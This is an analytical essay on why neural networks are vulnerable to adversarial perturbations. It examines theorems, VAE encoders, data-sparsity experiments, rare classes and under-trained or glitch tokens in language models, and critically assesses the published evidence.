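Each of the $m$ hidden neurons has a weight vector $w_i$ and applies a ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, to $z = w_i \cdot x$, so it is active when $w_i \cdot x$ is positive. The first-layer weights start out random with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and stay fixed, so training changes only the first layer. All the data lies in a subspace $P$ of dimension $d - \ell$, which leaves $\ell$ directions with no data.

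The gradient for each $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs. Those inputs lie in $P$, so every update lies in $P$ too, and the part of $w_i$ at right angles to $P$ never changes. Call that part $\hat w_i$. At a point $x_0$ in $P$, the slope in the empty directions is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the $k$ active neurons. This is a sum of random vectors, and its squared length averages $k\ell/(md)$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the length of this slope is at least

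$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}.$$

To check whether real data resembles this, Melamed and colleagues measured how variance is spread across directions in two image collections. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. If we treat the other 2,856 directions as empty and assume that half the neurons are active, the slope is almost certainly at least 0.48. An image with values of about 1 has a length of about 55. If the output for that image is 2 and the slope stays constant, a step of about 4 changes the class.

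The slope may not stay the same, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. A second theorem deals with this by constructing the perturbation explicitly. For an input with a positive output, add up the $\hat w_i$ of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each neuron's response depends mainly on its own term in the sum. The perturbation therefore raises the inputs of neurons that lower the output and reduces the inputs of those that raise it. Its direction doesn't depend on the image, apart from a reversal of sign between the two classes. If $k'$ is the number of active neurons that count against the current class, the perturbation needs a length of at most

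$$8\sqrt{2}\,|N(x_0)|\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}.$$

The constants make this second theorem weak at realistic sizes. It requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which for the CIFAR-10 figures allows at most eight hidden neurons. If two of the eight are active and opposed to the current class, and the output is 1, the guaranteed perturbation has length 47, not much shorter than the image vector itself. Melamed and colleagues describe the requirement on $\ell$ as a limitation of their proof technique.

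Their experiments give better evidence that the mechanism matters in practice. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after reducing the images to 32 directions, and then attacked 200 points. When they divided the first layer's initial weights by larger factors, attacks that left the data subspace needed larger perturbations to change the class, while attacks confined to the subspace needed perturbations of almost the same size as before. Only the initial weights differed, so they must have caused much of the sensitivity in the empty directions.

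Real data varies slightly even in the remaining directions, so the gradient there is weak rather than zero, as it is in the theorem. In CIFAR-10, the average variance in the 2,856 thin directions is about 1/250 of the average in the other 216. When gradient descent fits a linear model by minimizing squared error, it learns along each direction at a speed proportional to the variance there, so training would be about 250 times slower in a typical thin direction.

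Curvature also weakens the result. A circle is one-dimensional, but it extends in both directions of the plane, so data on it gives every weight a gradient. Melamed and colleagues pose as an open problem whether a similar theorem holds for curved surfaces.

### Weight decay and smaller initial weights

Unused weights keep their initial values only if nothing else in training acts on them. Weight decay does act on them, just as it shrinks the input vectors of tokens that never occur in training. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the untrained parts shrink by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps, and Melamed and colleagues show that the slope in the empty directions is then at most

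$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, plain gradient descent halves the unused weights every 13,900 steps and shrinks them by 99% in about 92,000. Momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update over to the next, can make this about ten times faster, so that it fits within an ordinary training run. In the linear example, the same 99% reduction would shrink the untrained weights from length 10 to 0.1, and the perturbation that used to reach the boundary would lower the output by only 0.01.

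Starting with smaller weights has the same effect. If the standard deviation of the initial weights is $1/(d\sqrt 2)$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the slope in the empty directions is at most $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10 images ($d = 3072$).

This is a good objection to the two-layer theorem as an account of modern networks. Developers routinely train ImageNet classifiers with weight decay, yet Sutton and colleagues found an adversarial perturbation for nearly every ImageNet image they tested, so leftover initial weights are unlikely to be the main reason those classifiers are fragile. But weight decay only removes weights that don't help reduce the loss. A weight along a thin direction can survive because it helps fit a handful of training examples, perhaps through a coincidence in the sample.

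### Does training favour smooth functions?

Networks with far more weights than training examples often predict well on new data, so training must favour some functions that fit the training data over others. Researchers call this preference implicit bias. If training favoured smooth functions, the third premise would fail in practice, even though nothing in the loss requires smoothness.

When a linear model is trained on squared error, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to the initial weights among those that fit the data, because its updates stay within the span of the training inputs. The model therefore keeps its initial slope in any direction perpendicular to that span. In the linear example, starting from zero gives a model that is flat along every axis except the first, and starting from random weights leaves the random slopes along those other axes unchanged.

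The function a network computes before training usually isn't flat, at least relative to the size of its outputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends and simplifies a line of work on this property of random, untrained networks. One theorem covers networks built from odd functions, for which $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$. For a fully connected network of this kind with $d$ inputs, some perturbation of at most $\tau/\sqrt{d-2}$ times the input's length flips the sign of the output with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$ (leaving aside an output of exactly zero). With 150,528 inputs, the size of an ImageNet image, a change of 2.8% of the input's length is enough with 95% probability.

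The proof uses the fact that nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region that fills half of it. An odd network gives positive outputs on half of the sphere and negative outputs on the other half, so nearly every input is close to one whose output has the opposite sign. For convolutional networks, $d$ is the number of channels at each position rather than the total number of pixel values, so the bound is vacuous for an ordinary image with three colour channels.

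The result about random weights implies that a tendency to stay near the initial function during training offers little protection against sensitivity to small perturbations. It doesn't establish how trained networks behave, because training changes the network.

A preference for large margins doesn't guarantee robustness either. Melamed and colleagues describe an earlier proof by Vardi and others about two-layer networks whose training points are nearly at right angles to each other. If training continues indefinitely, its implicit bias pushes the network toward maximising its margin, but every network it can converge to has a small adversarial perturbation at every training point. The margin here is relative to the size of the weights, so a large margin doesn't imply that the boundary is far away in input space. The proof also strictly limits the number of training points.

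The second premise, that many functions fit, can also help smoothness as well as harm it. Bubeck and Sellke, among others, showed that, under certain assumptions, a network with few parameters cannot both fit its training data exactly and have a small Lipschitz constant. A smooth solution therefore requires spare parameters, although these also make steep solutions possible.

### Variational autoencoders

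The argument applies most directly to the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns embeddings without labels. The encoder maps each input to a narrow Gaussian distribution over possible embeddings, and a second network, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the input from a random sample of that distribution. Training maximises a score called the evidence lower bound, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal.

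Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, traced the fragility of VAE embeddings to this score. They built a miniature VAE with a finite list of possible inputs, where the encoder has a separate centre and spread for each. If input $i$ occurs $s_i$ times in the training data and contributes $B_i$ to the score each time, the total is

$$\sum_i s_i B_i.$$

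For an input that never occurs, $s_i = 0$, so its centre and spread don't affect the total and stay at their initial values. After training, the miniature VAE reproduced the data distribution fairly well, but its encoder's outputs jumped erratically between neighbouring inputs.

The decoder was smooth, although it too learned only from the training data. During training it receives random draws from the cloud around each embedding and has to turn all of them into roughly the same input, so nearby embeddings decode to similar outputs. The encoder, by contrast, receives only the exact training examples. Good reconstructions and samples therefore provide little evidence about whether the encoder is stable.

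The miniature model leaves out an important property of real encoders, which use the same weights for all inputs, so that learning about one photograph changes the embeddings of similar ones. In the model, each input has its own parameters, and training on one input can't affect any other. Cemgil and colleagues chose separate parameters to imitate a very flexible network, so the example shows what the score permits but doesn't show how much a real architecture constrains the encoder.

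Experiments on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, suggest that the encoder of a standard VAE is constrained too little. Researchers trained the encoder without labels, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings for each of 17 attributes, such as glasses or a smile. Accuracy on unaltered photographs ranged from 71% to 98%. Under an attack with a perturbation limit of 0.1, accuracy fell to 0.0% for all 17 attributes.

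The team then trained an encoder with an extra loss term that pulls the embedding of each photograph toward that of an adversarially perturbed copy. Accuracy on unaltered photographs changed by at most 3 percentage points, but accuracy under attack rose to 86.5% for baldness, 33.0% for glasses and 0.6% for lipstick. Two encoders can evidently support the same tasks about equally well on ordinary photographs but differ greatly in how they respond to small changes, as the second premise requires.

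The highest accuracies under attack, for baldness and moustaches, may partly reflect how rare these attributes are in CelebA. A classifier can score well on a rare attribute by almost always predicting "no", and an attack then has to overcome a large margin. For more evenly divided attributes, such as smiling and gender, accuracy under attack was about 1% even with the smoother encoder. Rarity can't explain the whole improvement, though, because the standard VAE scored zero even on the rare attributes.

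Later work kept the basic approach. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) reinterprets the smooth encoder as one trained against the worst of a set of small input changes. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies adversarial training to a VAE's encoder to improve both robustness and the quality of generated images.

### The data sparsity hypothesis

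In *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022) made the general argument testable on image classifiers. They attribute adversarial vulnerability to large regions of input space that contain no training data and to the many redundant parameters in networks. Together, these allow classifiers with similar accuracy to have very different decision boundaries in the empty regions. In their view, the ideal boundary lies as far as possible from every class, with scores that change gradually in between.

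If empty space is the problem, putting training points there should help. The team made unlabelled points by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. They then trained networks to classify the real images while keeping the slope of the output small around both the real and the added points. As a cheap estimate of the slope, they compared each point $\psi$ with noisy neighbours $\psi'$ and penalised

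$$\frac{\|f(\psi') - f(\psi)\|_2}{\|\psi' - \psi\|_2}.$$

The table compares this method with ordinary training. The relative distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that the DeepFool attack found, divided by the length of the image. The survival rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classified correctly after projected gradient descent, an attack that increases the loss in many small steps. The third dataset, Imagenette, is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

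| Dataset | Training | Relative distance to boundary | Survival rate | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.203 | 0.02% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | Slope penalty and added points | 0.463 | 4.1% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.012 | 1.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Slope penalty and added points | 0.033 | 43.6% | 84.0% |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 0.009 | 0.01% | 87.2% |
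| Imagenette | Slope penalty and added points | 0.022 | 0.55% | 84.9% |

The distance to the boundary more than doubled on all three datasets. Survival improved substantially only on CIFAR-10, where ordinary accuracy fell by 7 points. The attack strengths differ between datasets, so the survival rates can't be compared across them.

These results don't separate the effect of the added points from that of the slope penalty, because ordinary training has neither. Paknezhad and colleagues therefore also compared training with and without the added points, using a stronger penalty on the Jacobian itself in both cases. Adding the points raised the relative distance by 12% on CIFAR-10 (from 0.0356 to 0.0398) and by 6% on Imagenette (from 0.0257 to 0.0273). They take the improvement as support for the hypothesis, but most of the benefit evidently came from the penalty at the real images.

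On MNIST, the same comparison gave relative distances of 5.61 without the added points and 10.83 with them. These are too large to be true distances to the nearest boundary. A straight line from an image of one digit to a correctly classified image of another must cross a boundary, and by the triangle inequality, two images of similar length are at most about twice that length apart, so the relative distance should be at most about 2. Either DeepFool failed to find much closer boundaries or the published figures contain an error of scale.

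The added points were also very far from the images. The noise in each pixel value had a standard deviation three times the average distance between two whole training images. Noise of this size typically moves a resized MNIST image, which has 1,024 values, by $3 \times \sqrt{1{,}024} = 96$ times that average distance, and a CIFAR-10 image by about 166 times. The points therefore didn't fill the thin shell around each image where adversarial examples lie. If they moved the boundary near the images, they must have done so indirectly, through weights that the network uses for all inputs.

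Adversarial training, which adds points only in that thin shell, did much better on Imagenette, raising the relative distance to 0.048 and the survival rate to 67%. Adding the distant points and the slope penalty as well barely changed either figure. Sensitivity to small perturbations seems to depend on coverage just around the data, and the empty space beyond it may matter little.

Constraining a model at sampled points may not constrain it between them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained classifiers to give every class the same probability on images of random noise. They still found nearby inputs that the classifiers assigned to a class with high confidence.

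### Unconstrained does not mean steep

The last step of the argument shows only that an unconstrained model can be steep. It can also be flat, and Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers become extremely confident far from the data in almost every direction.

Such a network divides input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and in each region its class scores are a linear function $Vx + a$. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between any two class scores changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical rows in $V$, the gap between the highest-scoring class and every other class grows without limit, and the highest-scoring class's probability approaches 1.

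Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. After 20 units the gap is about 10, and the predicted class has a probability of 99.995%. After 40 units the other class has a probability of about two in a billion, though no training example supports the prediction at either distance.

The scores keep changing at the same rate here, but the probability hardly responds to a small perturbation. The predicted class also becomes more stable farther out, because the margin $m$ grows with distance while the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the gap stays the same within the region. The safe radius $m/L$ therefore grows in proportion to $m$, as long as the perturbation stays inside the region. An absence of training data can thus make a classifier's prediction both wrong and very hard to change.

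Architecture decides which way this goes. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|_2^2}.$$

Far from every training point all the bumps fade to nothing, so the scores approach zero and the $K$ classes become equally likely. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. Every probability is then within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

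$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}.$$

With ten classes, $\alpha = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, every probability lies between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6. These probabilities are also flat, as are the scores, but the classes are almost tied, so a tiny change may alter which one ranks first. The ReLU network's decision is stable in empty space, even though its scores are steep there.

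The ReLU theorem describes what happens at unlimited distance from the data, but pixel values have a fixed range, so it doesn't apply directly to images. Networks do, however, make confident predictions on noise images within that range. Closer to the data, the line from a training image may cross many regions with different slopes, and the theorem doesn't limit how steep those slopes are.

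## Evidence on whether points in sparse regions fail first

If a shortage of training data makes a model fragile, then among the inputs the model handles correctly, those with fewer training examples nearby should fail under smaller perturbations. The prediction is limited to correctly handled inputs because models make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs even without perturbation. Several experiments are relevant to this prediction, and most find roughly the expected pattern. But rare inputs also tend to be difficult, and few of the experiments separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

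### How to test the prediction

A sound test needs a measure of sparsity, such as the average distance from each test input to its five or ten nearest training inputs in the representation space of a chosen layer. Feature collapse can make this measure misleading if the distances come from the model under attack, so repeating the measurement with a separately trained encoder is a useful check. The experimenter then groups the test inputs by distance and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output for each one. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses ten such groups to study a model that detects security flaws in code, but it counts ordinary errors and doesn't perturb the inputs.

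Sparse points could fail early without the encoder being any steeper there. The safe radius is $m/L$, so a point with half the margin fails at half the distance even if $L$ is the same. *USAD* (2026), which is about detecting attacks, measures the margin as the distance from an embedding $e$ to the nearest boundary of the final linear layer. If class $j$ has weights $w_j$ and bias $b_j$, and the model predicts class $y$, that distance is

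$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{(w_y - w_j)\cdot e + b_y - b_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2}.$$

Comparing sparse and dense points at the same distance from the boundary isolates the effect of the encoder's steepness. *USAD* makes a similar comparison with artificial data, first varying how widely the points spread while keeping their distance to the boundary fixed, then varying the distance while keeping the spread fixed.

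Researchers should hold the margin fixed when testing whether encoders are steeper where data is thin. But poor training coverage can itself shrink the margin, so a comparison at equal margins misses part of the harm. To find out only which inputs are at risk, researchers should let the margin vary.

In either case, a study needs to control for ambiguity. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 lies near the boundary between the two classes however much data there is, and it probably also has few close neighbours, because people seldom write such digits. The code study measured the share of an input's ten nearest training neighbours that belong to a particular class, and this could serve as a rough check. If half the neighbours carry a different label, the input is probably ambiguous.

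Differences in vector length can also be misleading, because long vectors, such as those of BERT's rare words, tend to be far from their neighbours in Euclidean distance, and length also affects the class scores. The simplest remedy is to compare vectors of similar length.

### The blind-spot study

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) came fairly close to this design in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They tested image classifiers that had been trained adversarially, meaning on inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss as much as possible. For each test image, they computed the average distance to the five nearest training images in a late layer. They attacked only the images the model classified correctly, and recorded how often a perturbation within the limit used in training changed the predicted class.

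On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks generally succeeded more often on images farther from the training set. The trend held whether distances came from the adversarially trained network or an ordinary one, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one encoder. The experiment uses data density in representation space as a proxy for training coverage. It does not control for margin or ambiguity, so the distant images may have been odd-looking ones close to a decision boundary.

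The comparison between datasets is much weaker evidence. CIFAR-10 had both the largest average distance to the training set (0.67, after normalisation) and the highest attack success rate (37.9%). But MNIST had a slightly smaller distance than Fashion-MNIST (0.40 against 0.42) and a higher success rate (9.7% against 6.4%). Zhang, Chen and colleagues also compared the overall distributions of training and test images, and this measure ranked the three datasets in the same order as attack success. But two rankings of three datasets would match by chance one time in six, and the attacks used a different perturbation limit for each dataset.

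In their second experiment, they changed the contrast and brightness of each test image by replacing every pixel value $x$ with $\alpha x + \beta$, then attacked the altered images. On MNIST, lowering the contrast to 70% left accuracy on unattacked images at 98.4%, but attack success rose from 9.7% to 82.5%, even though they also reduced the perturbation limit to 70%. The distances to the nearest training images barely changed, so neighbour distance, at least as measured with this encoder, can't explain the rise.

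The range of pixel values in training may explain this. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so on the study's pixel scale of −0.5 to 0.5, strokes are near 0.5 and the background is near −0.5. Adversarial training moved each pixel by up to 0.3. The training images therefore had strokes as dark as 0.2 and backgrounds as light as −0.2, but few values in between, apart from the grey edges of strokes. At 70% contrast the strokes are at 0.35, and a perturbation of 0.21 takes them to 0.14, which is within that rarely covered range. The table orders the published results by how close to mid-grey (zero) an attack can push the strokes or the background.

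| Contrast $\alpha$ | Brightness shift $\beta$ | Perturbation limit | Closest distance to mid-grey | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 52.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 75.2% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 94.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 95.5% |
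| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 98.6% |

Attack success never falls as the attack reaches deeper into the gap, and the four remaining settings, all with success above 93%, fit the same order. This explanation is conjecture, not a claim by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, and it wouldn't apply directly to Fashion-MNIST, where many pixels are already grey. If it's right, the dimmed digits lie in a region that looks dense in the embedding but that training didn't cover.

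### Slopes near the training data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how steeply a network's output changes with its input, rather than attack success. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST until it classified every training image correctly, then moved the input along ellipses through pixel space. Some ellipses passed through three training images of the same digit, others through three different digits, and others were random and almost certainly far from any real image.

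At each point they computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm measures the average response to random noise, but here it also constrains the worst-case response, which the spectral norm measures. The ten probabilities must sum to 1, so the output can change in at most nine independent directions, which makes the spectral norm at least a third of the Frobenius norm.

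The norm fell sharply near each training image and rose in between, and it rose more between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. It stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. The experiment compares training images with points away from the data manifold, so it doesn't show whether rare real images are more sensitive than common ones.

Some of the drop near training images comes from confidence. With two classes, if $s$ is the gap between the scores and $p$ is the probability of one class, then

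$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the classes are tied and about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. The probabilities would therefore be about 250 times flatter at a confidently classified image than at a boundary, even if the scores had the same slope at both. Novak and colleagues also counted how often neurons switched on or off along each path, which doesn't depend on the final confidence. They found fewer switches near the training images, so the function bends less there, but it isn't necessarily less steep.

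Another of their experiments helps check the role of density. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings, except that one network in each pair learned the true labels and the other learned random ones. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the networks with random labels had larger Jacobian norms at test images. The images and their neighbours were the same for both, so the density of the inputs can't explain the difference. Fitting labels that disagree between neighbours makes a network more sensitive to small changes in its input, and something similar may happen in regions where the true labels are ambiguous.

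### Rare classes

The number of training images in a class measures sparsity without depending on any encoder. It is a crude measure of training coverage and indicates little about local density, because a hundred near-identical photographs could lie very close together.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, 2021) used versions of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. After adversarial training, accuracy was lower on rarer classes, both on unaltered images and under attack. They used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and needs no tuning, and limited the change to each pixel to 8/255.

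Accuracy under attack is calculated over all images, including those the model misclassified before the attack. Dividing it by ordinary accuracy gives approximately the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, because an attack rarely corrects a mistake. The table shows this ratio for four levels of class imbalance. At a level of 100, the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest.

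| Imbalance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct images that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.7% | 26.0% | 46% |
| 50 | 62.3% | 28.2% | 45% |
| 20 | 74.1% | 32.0% | 43% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 35.5% | 45% |

Averaged over all classes, greater imbalance lowered accuracy under attack because the model misclassified more images even without an attack. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack hardly varied. Common and rare classes could still have changed in opposite directions, and there is some evidence that they did.

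Wu and colleagues compared the imbalanced set with the full, balanced CIFAR-10 and with a smaller balanced set with as many images in total as the imbalanced one. This lets us compare each class with itself across training sets, which matters because even with balanced training, birds, cats and deer were much easier to attack than the other classes. Of the image experiments discussed so far, this one best separates the effect of a class's rarity from that of its difficulty.

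The common classes were more robust after training on the imbalanced set than after balanced training. The most common class has no more images in the imbalanced set than in the full CIFAR-10, so its extra robustness must come from the scarcity of the others. Wu and colleagues attribute it to a bias in the predictions. A model that favours common classes gives them wider margins at the expense of rare ones, and this can happen without any difference in how steep the encoder is.

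One of their corrections supports that interpretation. After training, they lowered each class's score by an amount that grows with the logarithm of its number of images. With an imbalance of 50, this raised ordinary accuracy from 62.3% to 74.3%, but accuracy under attack only from 28.2% to 30.5%. The correction moves the boundaries without changing the encoder, so most of the newly corrected images must have ended up just on the right side of a boundary, where a small perturbation could still push them back across.

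The classifier's weight vectors were generally shorter for rare classes, and successful attacks tended to lengthen an image's embedding more than failed ones did. Changing these lengths could weaken an attack without making the model safer. When the team rescaled the weights by class size, accuracy was 39.1% under projected gradient descent but still only 28.2% under AutoAttack. Comparing rare and common classes with a single attack could therefore pick up differences in how well the attack works.

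Wu and colleagues; Zhang, Chen and colleagues; and Novak and colleagues did not control for the margin. Their results are consistent with encoders being steeper where data is sparse, but smaller margins alone would produce much the same results.

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) found that adversarial training was still weak on rare classes and attributed this mainly to the scarcity of examples. *TAET* (2025) argues that earlier work lacked a suitable measure of robustness on imbalanced data, and proposes one called balanced robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) found that training on altered copies of the images improves robustness considerably, and credits the greater diversity of examples. Altered copies add no new photographs, so this suggests that variety around the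 existing images matters as well as the number of images.

### Failures on under-trained tokens

For language models, there is better evidence that poor coverage causes failures, although the failures don't require a perturbation. Land and Bartolo look for under-trained tokens in the embedding tables and confirm them by prompting. If the model has a separate input table, they rank tokens by the length of their input vectors, shortest first. Otherwise, they average the output vectors of some tokens known to be unused and rank each token by the cosine similarity of its output vector to that average, highest first.

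The test covers the 2% of tokens most suspected of being under-trained. It uses repetitive prompts that would lead a model to produce any normal token with high probability. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

The ranking works well. Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo and found 191 that failed, including 175 of the 993 ranked most suspicious. About one in six of those 993 tokens failed, compared with one in 3,000 of the rest.

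Their counts for different models also help separate coverage from difficulty, because several models share a vocabulary but learned from different text. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use essentially the same vocabulary, which GPT-NeoX's developers built from their own training text. Of the 993 tokens tested in each model, 10 failed in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary and had 200 failures, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2 model. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed failures in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The strings are the same, so their intrinsic difficulty can't explain these differences. The models also differ in size and training procedure, but a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text is the most natural explanation.

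*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* used a broader definition, counting a token as faulty if a model failed to repeat it, spell it out or count its characters. The researchers tested seven models and found 7,895 such tokens among 182,517, or 4.3%, whereas Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. Some of the difference probably comes from the character-counting task, since a model can miscount the characters in a token it has learned well.

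In the same study, deleting one space completely changed a model's answer. OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome when the name was split into two tokens, "Nit" and "rome". Without the space before the name, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model produced text about curry dishes. The edit removes only one character, but it replaces well-used vectors with an unrelated and probably under-trained one. The example therefore shows how easily a typing error can lead to a poorly covered point, but not that the model's output changes sharply around that point.

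### Swapping tokens

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) compared rare and common tokens directly. Using a BERT model trained to judge film reviews, they replaced one token at a time with its nearest neighbor by cosine similarity and measured how far the sentence moved in the model's embedding layer. They sorted the tokens into ten groups by frequency, with up to 50 sentences in each. Replacing a rare token moved the sentence farther than replacing a common one.

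This result mostly measures the size of the perturbation, so it is weaker support for the prediction than it appears. The embedding layer comes before any words interact, so if only one token changes, the shift at that layer is the distance between the old vector and the new one, apart from a normalisation step. The result therefore adds little to the finding that rare words in BERT are farther from their nearest neighbours, mostly because their vectors are longer.

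A test of sensitivity would divide the change in a later layer by the change in the embedding layer and compare this ratio for rare and common tokens. Conti and colleagues followed substitutions through all twelve layers and found that the differences grew until the last layer, but they followed only the five substitutions in each sentence that had moved it least. These were mostly punctuation marks and numbers.

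The experiment in *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could be extended to test whether points in sparse regions fail first. Chan, Liu and colleagues used gradients to choose damaging token substitutions in four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, and compared them with random substitutions at the same positions. The chosen substitutions did more damage to the output of all six models. They didn't sort the substitutions by token frequency, so we don't know whether rare tokens did more of the damage. A fair comparison of rare and common tokens would also have to match how far each substitution moves the embedding.

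### Irregular points of token space

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, claim that language models give unstable outputs for certain tokens because of the geometry around them. They count the token vectors within a radius $r$ of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension $d$ with evenly spread tokens, this count grows in proportion to $r^d$, so plotting its logarithm against $\log r$ gives a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change of slope at a small radius suggests that the surface has a sharp point or a pinch near the token, or is at least strongly curved there.

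The test flagged 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and between 33 and 54 in each of three larger models, or roughly one token in a thousand. It measures local shape, not data density or training coverage. Some flagged tokens are ordinary words with two uses, such as "affect" and "monitor", which a model must have seen many times in training. The flagged tokens differ between Llemma and Mistral, which share a vocabulary, so the irregularities depend on training as well as on language.

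Robinson and colleagues argue from a theorem that these irregularities reach the output. Suppose that the token vectors have $\ell$ components and lie on a smooth surface of dimension $d$, and that the model reads $w$ tokens at a time. If we collect $m$ tokens of output, with

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w,$$

then almost any transformer, the architecture behind these models, preserves the shape of the input space in its outputs, including its irregular points. For Mistral, with $\ell = w = 4{,}096$ and an estimated $d$ of 48, 97 output tokens are enough. GPT-2 fails the condition if $d$ is 389, the estimate from small radii, but satisfies it if $d$ is 14, the estimate from larger ones.

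The theorem guarantees a topological embedding, which preserves shape by keeping distinct points distinct and not tearing the space, but may stretch or shrink distances by any amount. For example, a map that shrinks a pinched surface to a thousandth of its size preserves the pinch and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't imply instability, because it puts no lower limit on how far the output moves when the input changes. Robinson and colleagues did not measure whether prompts with irregular tokens produce more variable answers, and leave that experiment to future work.

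## How far low density explains adversarial examples

In the earliest account of adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested that these inputs occupy regions of such low probability that a test set rarely or never contains one, yet lie close to almost every test image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which take up none of the number line's length but come arbitrarily close to every point on it. Researchers often call these low-probability regions pockets, and the idea later motivated detectors that reject inputs where data density is low.

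The low-density explanation of adversarial examples combines three claims. The first is that natural data has low density at these examples. The second, which people often add, is that the examples lie off the data manifold. The third is that the shortage of data causes the model's errors there. Only the third would explain the errors, and it doesn't follow from the other two, because a classifier could have learned a bad rule from plentiful data and applied it everywhere, including where there is no data.

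### Low probability comes with accuracy

If a classifier is wrong on 1% of natural images, the region where it is wrong has a probability of 1% by definition. The errors of any accurate classifier therefore have low total probability, whatever causes them. A region can have low probability because its density is low or because it is very small. It is reasonable to guess that photographs with an attack's pixel pattern added have low density, but we can infer little from that about what causes the errors.

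The comparison with rational numbers also fails in one respect, because a wrong prediction, like a correct one, stays the same within some radius of the input. Errors therefore fill solid regions, and later experiments found that these regions can be large and contiguous.

*Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) offered an explanation that doesn't involve density. An image with 8 bits per pixel value discards all detail below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't respond to changes smaller than that. But a linear model adds up its inputs, and many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Take a linear score with 150,528 inputs and weights of $\pm 0.01$. Shifting every input by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

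$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

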